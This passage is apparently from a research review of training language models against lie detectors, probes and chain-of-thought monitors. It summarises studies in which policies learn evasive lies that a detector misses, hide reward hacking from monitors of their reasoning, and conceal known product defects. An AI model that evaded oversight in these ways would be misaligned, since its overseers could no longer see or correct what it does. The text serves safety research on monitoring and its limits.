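At β = 0.5 the multiplier is 7.4, and the policy lies 28% of the time. At β = 0.1, the experiment's default, the multiplier is about 22,000, and the policy almost always lies. If the reward model was trained on too few missed lies to score them above the truth, lying earns no extra reward and the multiplier is 1 at any β. This would explain the weak effect at a TPR of 91%.

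The calculation also shows that the penalty is less useful the more often the reference model lies. If the reference model told evasive lies half the time, the policy would lie 88% of the time even at β = 0.5.

With a very weak penalty (β = 0.001), every reply began with a stage direction about responding with caution and then attributed a vague, partial version of the facts to "initial reports". A developer would easily notice this template, but the lies at the default β were varied and fluent, so they would be harder to notice.

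For DPO, the size of the penalty, β, made no significant difference, and deception stayed below 10% even when β was extremely low. Cundy and Gleave see this as further evidence that DPO is safer. However, they ran this test at a TPR of about 90%, where β also mattered much less for GRPO, so the test doesn't show how DPO would behave with a weak penalty and a less sensitive detector.

### Lies that a lower threshold would catch

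The GRPO policy that lied 93% of the time learned to keep its detector scores below the threshold used in training, but many of its lies still scored much higher than truthful replies normally do. A lower threshold would catch them but would also cause more false alarms.

In one of Cundy and Gleave's examples, the AI curator of a virtual museum has invented a company's environmental achievements, and a visitor asks whether anyone has verified them independently. The detector gives the truthful reply in the dataset a lie probability of about 0.00000002 and the deceptive one more than 0.9999. Three replies from a GRPO policy scored 0.000002, 0.0006 and 0.12. The reply that scored 0.000002 admitted that nobody had verified the claims but still presented them as the company's real goals, and the one that scored 0.12 was a direct lie. A threshold of 0.999, which catches about 80% of the lies in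 the dataset, would miss all three replies, while a threshold of 0.0001 would catch the two with the highest scores.

Cundy and Gleave don't report how many lies each lower threshold would catch or how many false alarms it would cause. False alarms could be a serious problem with DPO. The DPO policy in the table above told the truth 85% of the time, but its replies had elevated scores, so a lower threshold would flag many honest ones.

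For their main results, Cundy and Gleave ran the detector on the original model's activations, both to label the data and to test the finished policies. Changes in a policy's own activations couldn't affect the reported rate of evasion, so these results demonstrate semantic evasion but can't show representation drift. An appendix plots the same detector's scores on the activations of three finished policies, using 100 questions. That comparison is relevant to drift, but they draw no conclusion about drift from it.

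Hollinsworth and colleagues later fitted new probes to the activations of trained policies. These probes missed about as many lies as the original detector did, so the lies were apparently no easier to detect from the trained policies' own activations. This comparison doesn't measure drift, because a new probe adjusts to any shift or rotation of the activations.

### The follow-up on larger models

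Hollinsworth and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models with 0.6 to 32 billion. Cundy and Gleave are co-authors, so this is not an independent replication. The team used a variant of GRPO and adjusted the KL penalty during training so that every policy moved about equally far from its reference model.

They again found that sensitive detectors led to mostly honest policies and insensitive ones to more deception. But deception declined more gradually as the TPR rose, so the sudden change at 70 to 75% may depend on details of the 2025 setup. At a TPR of 99%, the share of replies that were undetected lies fell from 34% for the smallest Llama to 14% for the largest. Part of this trend has little to do with the detector, because before this training the smallest models already gave deceptive replies about 80% of the time, often by making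 things up, while the largest did so less than 20% of the time.

In a statistical analysis of the runs, policies tended to be more deceptive when their reward model more strongly preferred undetected lies and when their reference model already told such lies more often. These two correlations were about equally strong in most comparisons. Another factor, such as model size, could explain them, but they support the idea that an honest reference model matters.

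The follow-up also suggests that the 2025 results understated how often evasive policies deceive. Hollinsworth and colleagues gave GPT-4o more detailed instructions for judging replies and compared its verdicts with those under the old instructions. For a policy trained at a TPR of 70%, the share of replies judged deceptive rose from 57.5% to 74%. A human reviewer considered 28 of the 33 disputed replies deceptive. In one, a museum curator asks whether the collection is ready for a gala. The assistant knows that a prized Ming vase is probably counterfeit, but talks about a new desk instead. Training had favoured lies that a probe would miss, and GPT-4o, which read the text, also missed many of them under the old instructions.

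### Recommendations and limits

Cundy and Gleave consider detector-assisted labelling safest when the detector catches more than 90% of lies in the kind of data being labelled, training uses a method that doesn't explore, such as DPO, and a strong penalty keeps the policy close to an honest reference model. They also recommend a held-out monitor to check whether the policy has adapted to the detector.

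A TPR above 90% is much easier to reach on DolusChat than elsewhere. The same probe supplied almost perfect labels there because it was trained on examples from the same dataset. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that, at a TPR of 90%, this probe wrongly flagged 0.3% of honest replies for Llama and 1.9% for Qwen. Probes trained on the MASK honesty benchmark flagged 3.7% for Llama and between 43% and 67% for Qwen. At the Qwen rates, the expensive labellers would have to review around half of all honest replies, and SOLiD would lose most of its cost advantage. When the 8-billion-parameter Llama was fine-tuned on its own replies, a probe trained on text from other models flagged more than half of the truthful ones at high TPRs. The team therefore advises developers to match the detector's training data to the fine-tuning data.

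A developer could reject flagged replies instead of reviewing them. In this variant, SOLiD-Defer, a truthful reply that the detector flags also gets a reward of −1, which gives the policy a reason to avoid the detector even when it tells the truth. In the 2025 experiment, one policy trained this way at a true positive rate of 95% lied considerably more. The follow-up found no such increase, even when the detector wrongly flagged about half of the truthful replies.

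DolusChat is also simpler than real preference data. Every pair has one lie and one truthful reply, and the lie always contradicts facts in the conversation, so a monitor could spot it from the text alone. The dataset doesn't measure how useful a reply is. Developers need cheap labellers mainly to choose between better and worse honest replies, which the experiment doesn't test. Cundy and Gleave add that developers of reasoning models are using lower and lower values of β, which would weaken the penalty that kept some of their policies honest. Larger models may also need fewer examples to learn which lies a detector misses, in which case a TPR of 90% might no longer be enough.

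## Rewards read from a frozen copy of the model

Cundy and Gleave used the original model's activations to label their data before reinforcement learning began. A developer can also keep a copy of the original model and use it to score new responses throughout training. The policy writes a response, the developer runs the text through the copy, and a probe on the copy's activations supplies the reward. Neither the copy nor the probe changes during the run.

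If h₀(y) stands for the copy's activations on a response y, a linear probe would give

reward for y = w · h₀(y) + b

The policy's weights don't appear in this formula, so each text has a fixed reward. The policy can't get a higher reward by processing the same text differently, which removes the incentive for representation evasion. Its activations may still drift as a by-product of training, which matters if the developer later runs the probe on the policy itself.

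Semantic evasion remains possible, as it was for Cundy and Gleave's policies. The frozen copy also can't detect anything the policy has learned that doesn't show up in its text. If an honest model and a lying one denied having a hidden goal in the same words, the copy would give both denials the same score. The design is therefore better suited to properties that the original model can assess from the text, such as whether a factual claim is true.

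### From a false claim to a reward

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used this design to reduce hallucinations, or made-up facts, in Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model. The researchers work at Goodfire, which develops tools for interpreting models' internal computations. Their prompts came from LongFact++, a set of about 20,000 questions that call for long, detailed answers on subjects such as medicine, law and history.

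Each answer contained about 65 checkable claims, such as names, dates and citations. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable model with web search, labelled nearly 5 million claims. It found 65% supported and 23% unsupported, and left the rest undecided.

The researchers trained four probes on the original model's activations. The first locates claims by predicting, for each token, whether it belongs to the same claim as the previous token. The second estimates the probability that a claim is false and flags the claim if that probability is 0.7 or higher. On separate validation data, this second probe had an AUC of 0.94.

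The policy then receives each flagged claim in a separate conversation. It chooses to keep, retract or correct the claim, and writes a short continuation to match. A correction must supply the right fact. In one example, the policy had cited a nonexistent paper on wearable electronics. It retracted the claim, writing that it wasn't familiar with the paper and that the user should check the citation.

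The last two probes provided the reward. One estimated whether a retraction withdrew the actual error, and the other estimated whether a correction fixed it without adding a new one. The researchers had trained both probes on Gemini's grades of the original model's attempts. For each flagged claim, the policy wrote 32 responses, and training reinforced those with above-average rewards. Training lasted 360 steps and included a KL penalty. Every 192 steps, the researchers replaced the penalty's reference model with the current policy.

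Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800. Prasad and colleagues estimate that Gemini's web searches alone would have cost $344,000 if Gemini had graded every response.

### Simple probes and extra scores

The first of two safeguards against semantic evasion was to keep the probes small. A language model used as a reward model can fit its training labels in many ways, some of which fail on new text. The reward probes have only a single attention layer and depend on features that Gemma already computes. But they were trained on a lot of data. The correction probe learned from 489,260 graded attempts at the same task, which made it an in-domain probe like the one that suppressed hacking in Wong and colleagues' experiments.

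The second safeguard was a set of checks by the frozen original model, which judged the text of each response in words:

| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Illegible, badly formatted or too long | −0.2 |
| Too vague, or mentions the grading | 0 |
| Keeps the claim, or doesn't match the chosen action | 0 |
| Acceptable retraction | 0.65 × (probe's score − λ), with the bracket limited to 0.1–0.95 |
| Acceptable correction | Probe's score, limited to 0.1–0.95, or to 0.65 at most if it isn't specific enough |

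Retractions are easier than corrections because they require no knowledge of the right answer. The researchers wanted 40% retractions, so they adjusted λ after every step:

new λ = λ + 0.2 × (share of retractions − 0.4)

If 90% of the acceptable responses were retractions, λ would rise by 0.1. This adjustment seems to have been necessary, because without λ the policy might have ended up retracting nearly everything the probe flagged. In the first 60 steps, the share of flagged false claims that the policy correctly retracted rose from 13% to 50%, while the share it fixed fell from 4% to 3%. By step 96, it was retracting 21% and fixing 10%.

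The reward rules also gave nothing for keeping a claim, even a true one that the probe had flagged by mistake. As a side effect, the trained policy kept none of these wrongly flagged claims, while the original model kept about 37%. Prasad and colleagues count each true claim the policy didn't keep as a new error, so their headline figure already includes them.

### What the 58% consists of

Prasad and colleagues report 58% fewer hallucinations, but this figure describes the trained policy together with its probes. While the policy writes an answer, the probes flag claims, and the system inserts the policy's retraction or correction before the answer continues. For each insertion, the policy writes 32 candidates and the reward probes help choose one. Their full results, averaged over three random seeds, give the following counts:

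| Stage | False claims per answer | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | – |
| Trained policy, without insertions | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Trained policy, with insertions | 9.6 | 35 points |
| After crediting the errors that insertions resolved | 7.4 | 13 points |

Only the first 10 points of the reduction would remain if someone used the trained policy without the probes. Even that part was an indirect effect, because training rewarded the policy for handling flagged claims, not for writing fewer false claims in the first place.

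Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, the company's own account of the work, reports that inserting the original model's retractions and corrections into answers achieves 24.9 points of the 35-point reduction without training. An early correction can prevent later claims that would have built on the mistake, and it may also make the model more careful. Answers with insertions contained about 59 claims instead of 64, so some of the reduction came from the model making fewer claims.

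Training still made a large difference to the complete system. With one candidate per flagged claim, the full results imply that hallucinations fell by about 31% for the original model with insertions and 57% for the trained policy. Choosing among 32 candidates added only about one percentage point. Prasad and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma on the data used to train the reward probes. That model achieved a 39% reduction with insertions but hallucinated as much as before without them, though they tested only one seed.

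The policy's answers without insertions contained as many claims as the original model's, so it didn't achieve its 10 points by saying less. Gemini preferred the policy's answers in 50.9% of comparisons, and the policy's scores on standard benchmarks barely changed. However, about 3% of answers with insertions contained a new kind of error. In an answer about a real Supreme Court case, for example, the policy corrected a detail, then wrote that it didn't know the case at all, and then kept discussing the case and retracting what it had written.

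### Probe accuracy after training

Prasad and colleagues tested the two monitoring probes on the trained policy's own activations, keeping the threshold at 0.7. Without insertions, the probes caught 61% of false claims, compared with 62% before training, and 88% of their flags were correct. A large shift in the activations would probably have changed these figures, so the threshold still seems to work. With insertions, the share caught fell from 62% to 56%, perhaps because the insertions prevented some of the more obvious errors.

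This is only weak evidence that probes keep working when models are trained against them. The monitoring probes' scores were not part of the reward, so the policy could not increase it by fooling them.

A more relevant test used the reward probes to choose among responses. The policy wrote 32 responses to each flagged claim. The system identified the most common action among them, then chose the response with the highest probe score for that action. It resolved about 55% of the false claims, whether the scores came from the original model's activations or the trained policy's.

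That result concerns only the order of the scores. The reward probes could also have lost some accuracy on the policy's activations without much effect on this test, because a single response from the trained policy already resolved 52%.

The threshold could still have failed, as it did in *Honesty Is a Race* (2026). That paper studies models that learn to bluff through reinforcement learning. It uses a probe, fitted to the original model, for whether a problem's answer can be derived, and a positive score means "derivable". In ten runs that went wrong, the probe's AUC on the trained models was still 0.92 to 0.99. But problems with no derivable answer had average scores between +2 and +13, so at the original threshold the probe typically classified them as derivable.

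Neither test on Gemma could detect semantic evasion. The evidence against semantic evasion is that Gemini found fewer false claims when it checked the finished answers with web search. But Gemini had also provided the labels for the probes, so a consistent mistake by Gemini could have affected both the reward and the evaluation. The researchers checked more than 500 labels and grades by hand to reduce this risk.

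Some of the grades are debatable. In one randomly chosen example, the policy had attributed a finding about cancer cells to a 2010 study. Its correction denied that the study existed and credited the finding to "numerous studies" instead. Gemini graded the error as fixed, but a stricter grader might have called this a retraction with general background added.

### Why the policy learned to correct itself

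Before training, 69% of the model's attempts at a retraction succeeded, so reinforcement learning had plenty of honest responses to strengthen. Nothing else in the reward favoured leaving a false claim in place. In the programming task used by Wong and colleagues, by contrast, the faulty tests rewarded the model for cheating, and honest attempts often failed.

Gemma's activations also contained information about factual errors that the model didn't use well in its writing. Prasad and colleagues had the untrained model write 256 responses to each flagged claim. A single response resolved 17% of false claims. Choosing among the 256 with the reward probes raised this to 34%, and choosing with Gemma's own written ratings raised it to 22%. In an earlier version of the experiment, training on Gemma's written ratings made the policy hallucinate more.

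Goodfire suggests several reasons why a model might fail to use information it has. The model may assign some probability to the user wanting fiction rather than facts, or earlier training may have rewarded fluent, confident answers. The parts of the network that check facts may also have too little influence on the parts that generate text. If any of these hypotheses is correct, the policy could improve by using information it already has.

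Prasad and colleagues conclude that freezing the copy was effective and that learning the intended behaviour was easier than evading the probe. The results support the second conclusion better than the first, because none of the configurations in the full results trained on the policy's own activations. The experiment therefore can't show whether the policy would have evaded a probe that read those activations. Prasad and colleagues also accept that evasion might appear with more optimization.

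### Replications and related designs

Goodfire has described a reproduction of the method on Silico, its own platform for training models. The reproduction is a useful test of the software, but Goodfire has a financial interest in the result. It sells Silico for $1,000 a month, according to *Thinking in Silico*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Goodfire's chief technology officer. In November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported OpenAI's interest in buying the company. Outsiders can examine a selection of the answers in a public viewer on Goodfire's website, which shows them before and after training with the detected errors marked.

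The closest independent work uses a similar idea on a different task. Jia, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards*, trained a system that answers questions from supplied documents. One part rewrites the question, another selects the evidence, and a third writes the answer. All three earn the same reward:

reward = α · overlap with the correct answer − λ · hallucination risk

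Jia and colleagues trained a small network on pairs of true and false answers from another dataset, then froze it. The network estimates the risk from the average strength of selected attention heads' outputs while the model processes the answer. The share of answers with unsupported claims was lower than with the best competing system, by 10.7 percentage points for Qwen3-8B, 5.6 for Llama3-8B and 3.3 for Llama2-13B.

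These results support the use of internal signals as rewards, but they may not be a test of frozen-copy scoring. Jia and colleagues froze the main model and trained small sets of added weights, called adapters, for each part. They calculated the risk in a "generator-side scoring pass". If that pass includes the generator's adapter, training can change the activations that determine the reward, which makes representation evasion possible again.

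Other developers deliberately read rewards from the model as it trains. The post *mechanistic interpretability as reward signal for rl* describes a framework that calculates a reward at every token from the policy's current activations. This avoids running a second model, but it brings back the incentive for representation evasion.

Goodfire has also built probes for reward hacking, a harder case because hacks earn reward from the task itself. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) proposes using these probes to pause runs and find training tasks that need fixing. Goodfire is still researching how such measures could prevent models from learning to hack.

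## Monitors that read the model's written reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer, and a monitor can read this text instead of the activations. Monitorability is how well an observer can tell what a model is doing. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) described written reasoning as a unique opportunity to notice when a model intends to misbehave. They warned that this opportunity may be fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

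Written reasoning and activations are both intermediate steps between a prompt and an answer. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) treats reasoning as another internal representation, which a model learns because it helps produce a good output. Ordinary training doesn't require the reasoning to preserve the details a monitor needs.

Unlike activations, however, reasoning is text that the model writes itself. If the model writes reasoning z and then an output o in response to a prompt x, the policy gradient has a separate term for each:

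∇E[R] = E[R · ∇log π(z | x)] + E[R · ∇log π(o | x, z)]

The first term changes how likely the model is to write particular reasoning. If a monitor lowers the reward R whenever the reasoning mentions a hack, training makes such reasoning less likely. A probe penalty that acts only through the reward doesn't act on the activations this directly. Drift can't cause a fixed text monitor to miss bad reasoning, just as it can't with a probe on a frozen copy, so the policy can evade the monitor only by writing different reasoning before the same bad action.

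The first term is present even when R depends only on the output. A high reward for an output also reinforces the reasoning that preceded it, so hiding the reasoning from the monitor isn't enough to keep training from changing it.

### What pressure on reasoning did in a Gemini run

Google measured the effect of direct pressure in a small existing training run that wasn't part of any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, features of solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, while terms related to hacking became 61% less common. The share of cases in which the model didn't mention the hack rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

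Suppose the number of hacks also rose by 26%, from 100 to 126. The number the model mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80, while the number it left unmentioned would have risen from about 11 to 46. A developer who counted only the mentioned hacks would have concluded that hacking had fallen by a tenth. If a monitor caught every mentioned hack and no others, its true positive rate would have fallen from 89% to 64%.

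In a comparable Google run, the reward no longer depended on the reasoning, and the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the change. The run was small, though, and most hacks were still visible in the reasoning when it ended.

### Reasoning that entered the reward by accident

OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that they accidentally exposed models' reasoning to the reward during training. OpenAI built a system to detect such errors, ran it on past training, and found that graders (language models whose scores feed into the reward) could read the reasoning of several models it had since released. OpenAI showed a draft of its disclosure to Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that graders could read the reasoning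 in 1.5% of training responses for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

OpenAI then looked for damage by comparing graders that could read the reasoning with graders that couldn't, and found no clear difference in the rewards. It also tracked a score from *Monitoring Monitorability*, which introduced a broad set of monitorability tests. The score stayed fairly constant during the affected stages of training. OpenAI reran the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, but not for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and again saw no effect on the score.

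Redwood Research considers this moderately strong evidence that the exposure did little harm, and estimates that it removes 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise cause. But the measurements could miss a weak effect. Graders that could read the reasoning agreed with graders that couldn't about as often as two graders without access to it agreed with each other when their prompts differed slightly. If the two without access disagreed 3% of the time, an extra 1% of disagreement caused by reading the reasoning might not show up.

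A weak effect could still matter if it were concentrated on rare admissions. In Redwood's hypothetical case, the model mentions power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected responses, and the grader lowers the reward only for those. The grader would then penalize about 15 responses in a million (0.1% of 1.5%, though Redwood prints a figure ten times higher). Over a very long training run, the model might learn to stop mentioning such goals, while the monitorability score stayed the same because the rest of its reasoning hadn't changed. OpenAI's staff told Redwood they thought this unlikely but couldn't share their reasons.

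Even in that case, the model's reasoning would probably still reveal a harmful plan. The developer would mainly lose evidence about the model's goals. Redwood puts the chance that the training suppressed mentions of misaligned goals or other worrying things at perhaps 3%.

OpenAI also ran experiments to find out how much grading it takes to change a model's reasoning. All but one of these experiments had more affected samples than any of the released models, and various amounts of training did not change the properties OpenAI measured. Redwood finds this convincing for those properties, but thinks rare admissions might disappear at a different rate.

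Anthropic exposed its models' reasoning to the reward function in a larger share of training. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* collects the company's disclosures. A technical error gave the reward function access to the reasoning in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had already exposed the reasoning in under 0.01% of Opus 4.6's episodes, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic seems to have had no clear policy on whether to keep reasoning out of the reward for the earlier Claude Opus 4.

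Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that Anthropic's models put noticeably less of their thinking into words than OpenAI's do, but he doesn't think the accidents are the main cause. He thinks the models don't distinguish sharply between their reasoning and their answers, so training on the answers also affects the reasoning. The two companies' models differ in many other ways, so testing this would take a controlled comparison.

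Simple checks could have found the larger errors. Redwood suggests inspecting 100 random examples of exactly what the reward function receives. If 8% of them contain reasoning, the chance of drawing none is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.02%. The chance of missing an error is 22% if it affects 1.5% of examples and 99% if it affects 0.01%. A developer can search for rarer errors automatically by altering only the reasoning in many stored responses and checking whether the reward changes.

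Outsiders still have little information for judging how well a model's written reasoning can be monitored. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that developers publish four indicators of the reasoning's quality and how well monitors work with it. In an audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, no company disclosed all four.

### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

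Anwar and colleagues tried to repair reasoning that had become less useful to monitors. They rewarded reasoning for being informative about the output, without using a monitor or labels of good and bad behaviour. They aimed to raise the conditional mutual information between reasoning and output, which measures how much the reasoning reveals about the output beyond what the prompt does.

For each prompt, the model writes several responses, each with its own reasoning. The algorithm then calculates how likely each output would have been after each of the other pieces of reasoning:

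reward for zᵢ = (1 / length of oᵢ) × [log P(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log (average of P(oᵢ | x, zₖ) over all k)]

Suppose a model writes four responses to a programming problem, and one of them just prints the answers the tests expect. If the model openly plans this in its reasoning, that output might have a probability of 0.8 after that reasoning and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the reasoning from the other three responses. The average is 0.3, so the bracket is log (0.8 / 0.3), or about 0.98. If all four pieces of reasoning are equally vague, the output is equally likely after each of them, and the bracket is zero.

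The model could also earn this reward with a private code, for example by writing "blue" before every hack. The group's earlier paper, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, shows that mutual information is necessary for monitoring but not sufficient, because the monitor must also be able to extract the information. Anwar and colleagues therefore limit how far the model can change which outputs follow a given piece of reasoning. The original model wouldn't usually hack after writing "blue", so a policy that did would count against this limit. The limit, ε, applies to the χ² divergence, which they chose over the KL divergence because earlier work found it more robust.

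They also cap the reward at the 75th percentile of each group, so that training concentrates on the least informative reasoning.

A model that announces a hack and then carries it out can earn as much reward as one that announces an honest solution and then writes it. Anwar and colleagues describe two ways monitorability can improve. The model may keep its behaviour and reveal it, or it may switch to different reasoning that leads to different behaviour.

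*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) tests three training methods, one of which does use a monitor and rewards the policy according to the monitor's results. Monitorability scores generally improved, by amounts that varied with the method and the models. Rewarding the policy when the monitor is right is very different from penalizing it when the monitor flags something, because a policy that hacks gains from being caught. The policy may still adapt to that particular monitor, which it can't do under Anwar and colleagues' reward because that reward doesn't use one.

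### Three models with damaged reasoning

The first test was on GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model that Anwar and colleagues had trained to reason more briefly. Shorter reasoning is cheaper, but it can leave out steps a monitor needs. A language model rated the reasoning from 0 to 4 for completeness and for readability, and they took the geometric mean of the two ratings. These are the results with the looser of two limits (ε = 1), starting from the model with the most compressed reasoning:

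| Test questions | Original score | Score after shortening | Share of loss recovered | Share of token savings kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 3.79 | 3.48 | 56% | 80% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 3.96 | 3.87 | 42% | 82% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 3.87 | 3.63 | 24% | 73% |

The model trained on questions like those in the first row, and it recovered less on the other two sets. The initial losses were small, at most 0.31 points on a four-point scale. Readability ratings also don't directly measure how many bad actions a monitor would catch.

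The other two models did misbehave. One was a small Qwen model that the team had trained on Python problems until it often passed the visible tests with faulty code, while its reasoning gave a monitor little sign of this. The other was a customer-support version of GPT-OSS-120B that denied known product defects. It had learned to make its strategy less legible from synthetic documents about monitoring, without any reward or penalty on its reasoning. The last column below multiplies the rate of bad behaviour by the share that the monitor missed:

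| Model and training | Bad behaviour | Share the monitor caught | Missed cases per 100 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python, before repair | 86.3% | 1.4% | 85 |
| Python, reward only | 10.7% | 54.5% | 5 |
| Python, reward and limit | 26.6% | 37.4% | 17 |
| Product defects, before repair | 55.6% | 39.5% | 34 |
| Product defects, reward only | 0% | – | 0 |
| Product defects, reward and limit | 24.5% | 93.1% | 2 |

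(For product defects, the figures cover only responses to questions about a defective product.)

In the Python task, most of the improvement came from the model hacking less often. If it had kept hacking in 86.3% of responses and the monitor had caught 37.4% of those hacks, 54% of responses would have been undetected hacks, compared with the actual 17%. Anwar and colleagues confirmed this by swapping reasoning between the models. The repaired model wrote more correct programs mainly because of its reasoning, which would also have led the damaged model to write correct code.

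The reward on its own had serious drawbacks in the Python task, although it seems to do better in the table. Without the limit, the monitor's false positive rate rose to 20.1%, compared with 3.9% with the limit. Only 20.7% of responses solved the problem, compared with 48.6% with the limit, and the results varied widely between runs. About a quarter of the monitor's flags would have been correct without the limit, compared with more than three quarters with it.

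With product defects, the reward alone made the model disclose every defect, which left no concealed defects for the monitor to miss. The original model had disclosed 98.8% of them before it was trained to conceal them. The limit probably kept the repaired model closer to the concealing model it started from, because the limit restricts all changes from that model, good or bad.

According to the abstract, the method recovers most or all of the lost monitorability. That fits the results on product defects, but on the mathematics questions the method recovered less than a quarter. All three models were also built for the experiment, and Anwar and colleagues leave open whether the method works on stronger models whose reasoning has deteriorated on its own, or whether its effects persist after further training.

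### Clearer reasoning also helped a probe

Anwar and colleagues also applied the method to a model with no induced damage, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They cut its reasoning off at various points and had two text monitors and a linear probe predict whether the finished response would be safe. The probe read the activations at the last token before the cut. Balanced accuracy rose for all of them on all three sets of harmful requests. The table shows the probe beside the better of the text monitors:

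| Test set | Text monitor, before and after | Linear probe, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 63.8% → 74.6% | 71.4% → 80.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 68.1% → 73.4% | 74.1% → 77.1% |
| SORRY-Bench | 64.5% → 69.8% | 68.5% → 73.6% |

The probe was more accurate than the text monitors both before and after the training. The results suggest that making the reasoning more informative can also make the activations easier to read. The training used no probe scores, so it didn't test whether a probe stays accurate when a model is trained against it.

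Reasoning can also look clear without affecting the answer. To test this, Anwar and colleagues had models continue from longer and longer portions of their reasoning, and checked whether any added passage changed the probability of the final answer. On a set of ethical questions whose prompt hinted at one answer, the share of reasoning texts with at least one such passage rose from 24% to 32%. The confidence intervals overlap, and the texts had more than doubled in length, which gave them more chances to contain an influential passage.

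### Models that need to write less down

Written reasoning can become less useful to monitors even if training puts no pressure on it. Redwood distinguishes a model's propensity to write its thinking down from its need to do so. Penalties on reasoning probably reduce mainly the propensity. The need falls as models become more capable, because they can do more of a task without writing anything.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) separates two abilities that make monitoring harder. One is solving problems without written reasoning, and the other is controlling what the reasoning looks like when asked to. The first improved with lower perplexity and with some changes in architecture. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after its initial training:

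perplexity = exp(−average of log P(next token))

A model's perplexity falls from 4 to 2 when the probability it gives every actual next token rises from 25% to 50%. Developers lower perplexity to make models better at almost everything, so this loss of monitorability comes with ordinary progress. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that lower perplexity reduces monitorability and notes that architecture can add to the effect. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which passes activations through the same layers several times and so allows more computation before each written token.

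It is harder to tell whether ability or training pressure explains a model's control over its reasoning. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase this control, and neither has to involve a penalty on the reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI had reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their reasoning, and that control declined quickly with more post-training (the training that follows the initial learning from text). The effect of training may depend on the kind of training and on the model. Cheng found that Gemini models are an exception to the low scores, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control than any current model. Nobody noticed this when Google released it because the benchmark didn't exist yet.

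*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that ordinary reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers can also improve monitorability, though training on very hard tasks brought almost no gain. Allowing longer contexts during training could reduce the gains even when it improved the model's performance.

OpenAI calls its two measures imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) also warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops. A developer can avoid some of the damage by keeping monitors' scores out of the reward, and might repair some of it with training like Anwar and colleagues'. But neither step would make a model need written reasoning for problems it can already solve without it.

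## Whether to train on internal signals at all

Some researchers want developers to keep every monitor's score out of training. In *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that if an AI produces an output X by some method M, and a developer inspects M with a technique T, the developer may train on X but never on M or T. M covers both activations and written reasoning, and T might be a probe or a language model that reads the reasoning.

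Mowshowitz's reason is that developers need T to detect misbehaviour. If training penalizes whatever T detects, the model learns to evade T, and developers can't see what the model is doing when it matters most. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, made a less absolute version of this argument in 2022. He wrote that optimizing against a detector of unaligned thoughts favours both more aligned thoughts and unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. After training on T, a developer can no longer use T to tell which of these the training produced.

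Mowshowitz was responding to an OpenAI experiment in which a monitor read a model's reasoning during training on coding tasks and lowered the reward when it found signs of cheating. At first, this produced a more capable model that cheated no more than one trained without the monitor. Later, the reasoning came to look harmless while the cheating continued. Mowshowitz thinks a model first learns to stop cheating, because that is easier than fooling the monitor, and learns to fool it only under much more pressure. If so, the good results from Libon and colleagues' short runs are weak evidence about longer training.

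The experiment may have made evasion unusually easy. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) relays Josh Levy's objection that the monitor saw the model's reasoning but not its actions, so the model only had to change what it wrote before cheating. If the monitor had also seen the code, solving the problem honestly might have been easier than disguising the cheating in both the reasoning and the code.

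Training only on a model's outputs doesn't fully protect its reasoning either, since rewarding an output also reinforces the reasoning before it. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* points out that a model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may also generalize to writing safe-looking reasoning. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, whom Mowshowitz quotes, adds that a smart enough deceptive model could leave its deception out of its reasoning even if nobody had trained on the reasoning.

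John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objects to training on a model's outputs as well. He argues that penalizing bad outputs also rewards bad behaviour that looks good, which makes the remaining problems harder to find. He would rather researchers learned to read a model's concepts well enough to write the right goal into it directly, which nobody can do yet.

### The case for studying it

Neel Nanda, a co-author of Wong and colleagues' study, argued in 2026 that training on internal signals is a reasonable subject for research. In passages quoted in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, he points out that all training optimizes some imperfect measure of what developers want. He sees no fundamental reason to allow training on outputs but forbid training on activations, since the effect of each is an empirical question. Activations might also reveal things that outputs can't, such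 as whether a model behaved well only because it detected that it was being watched.

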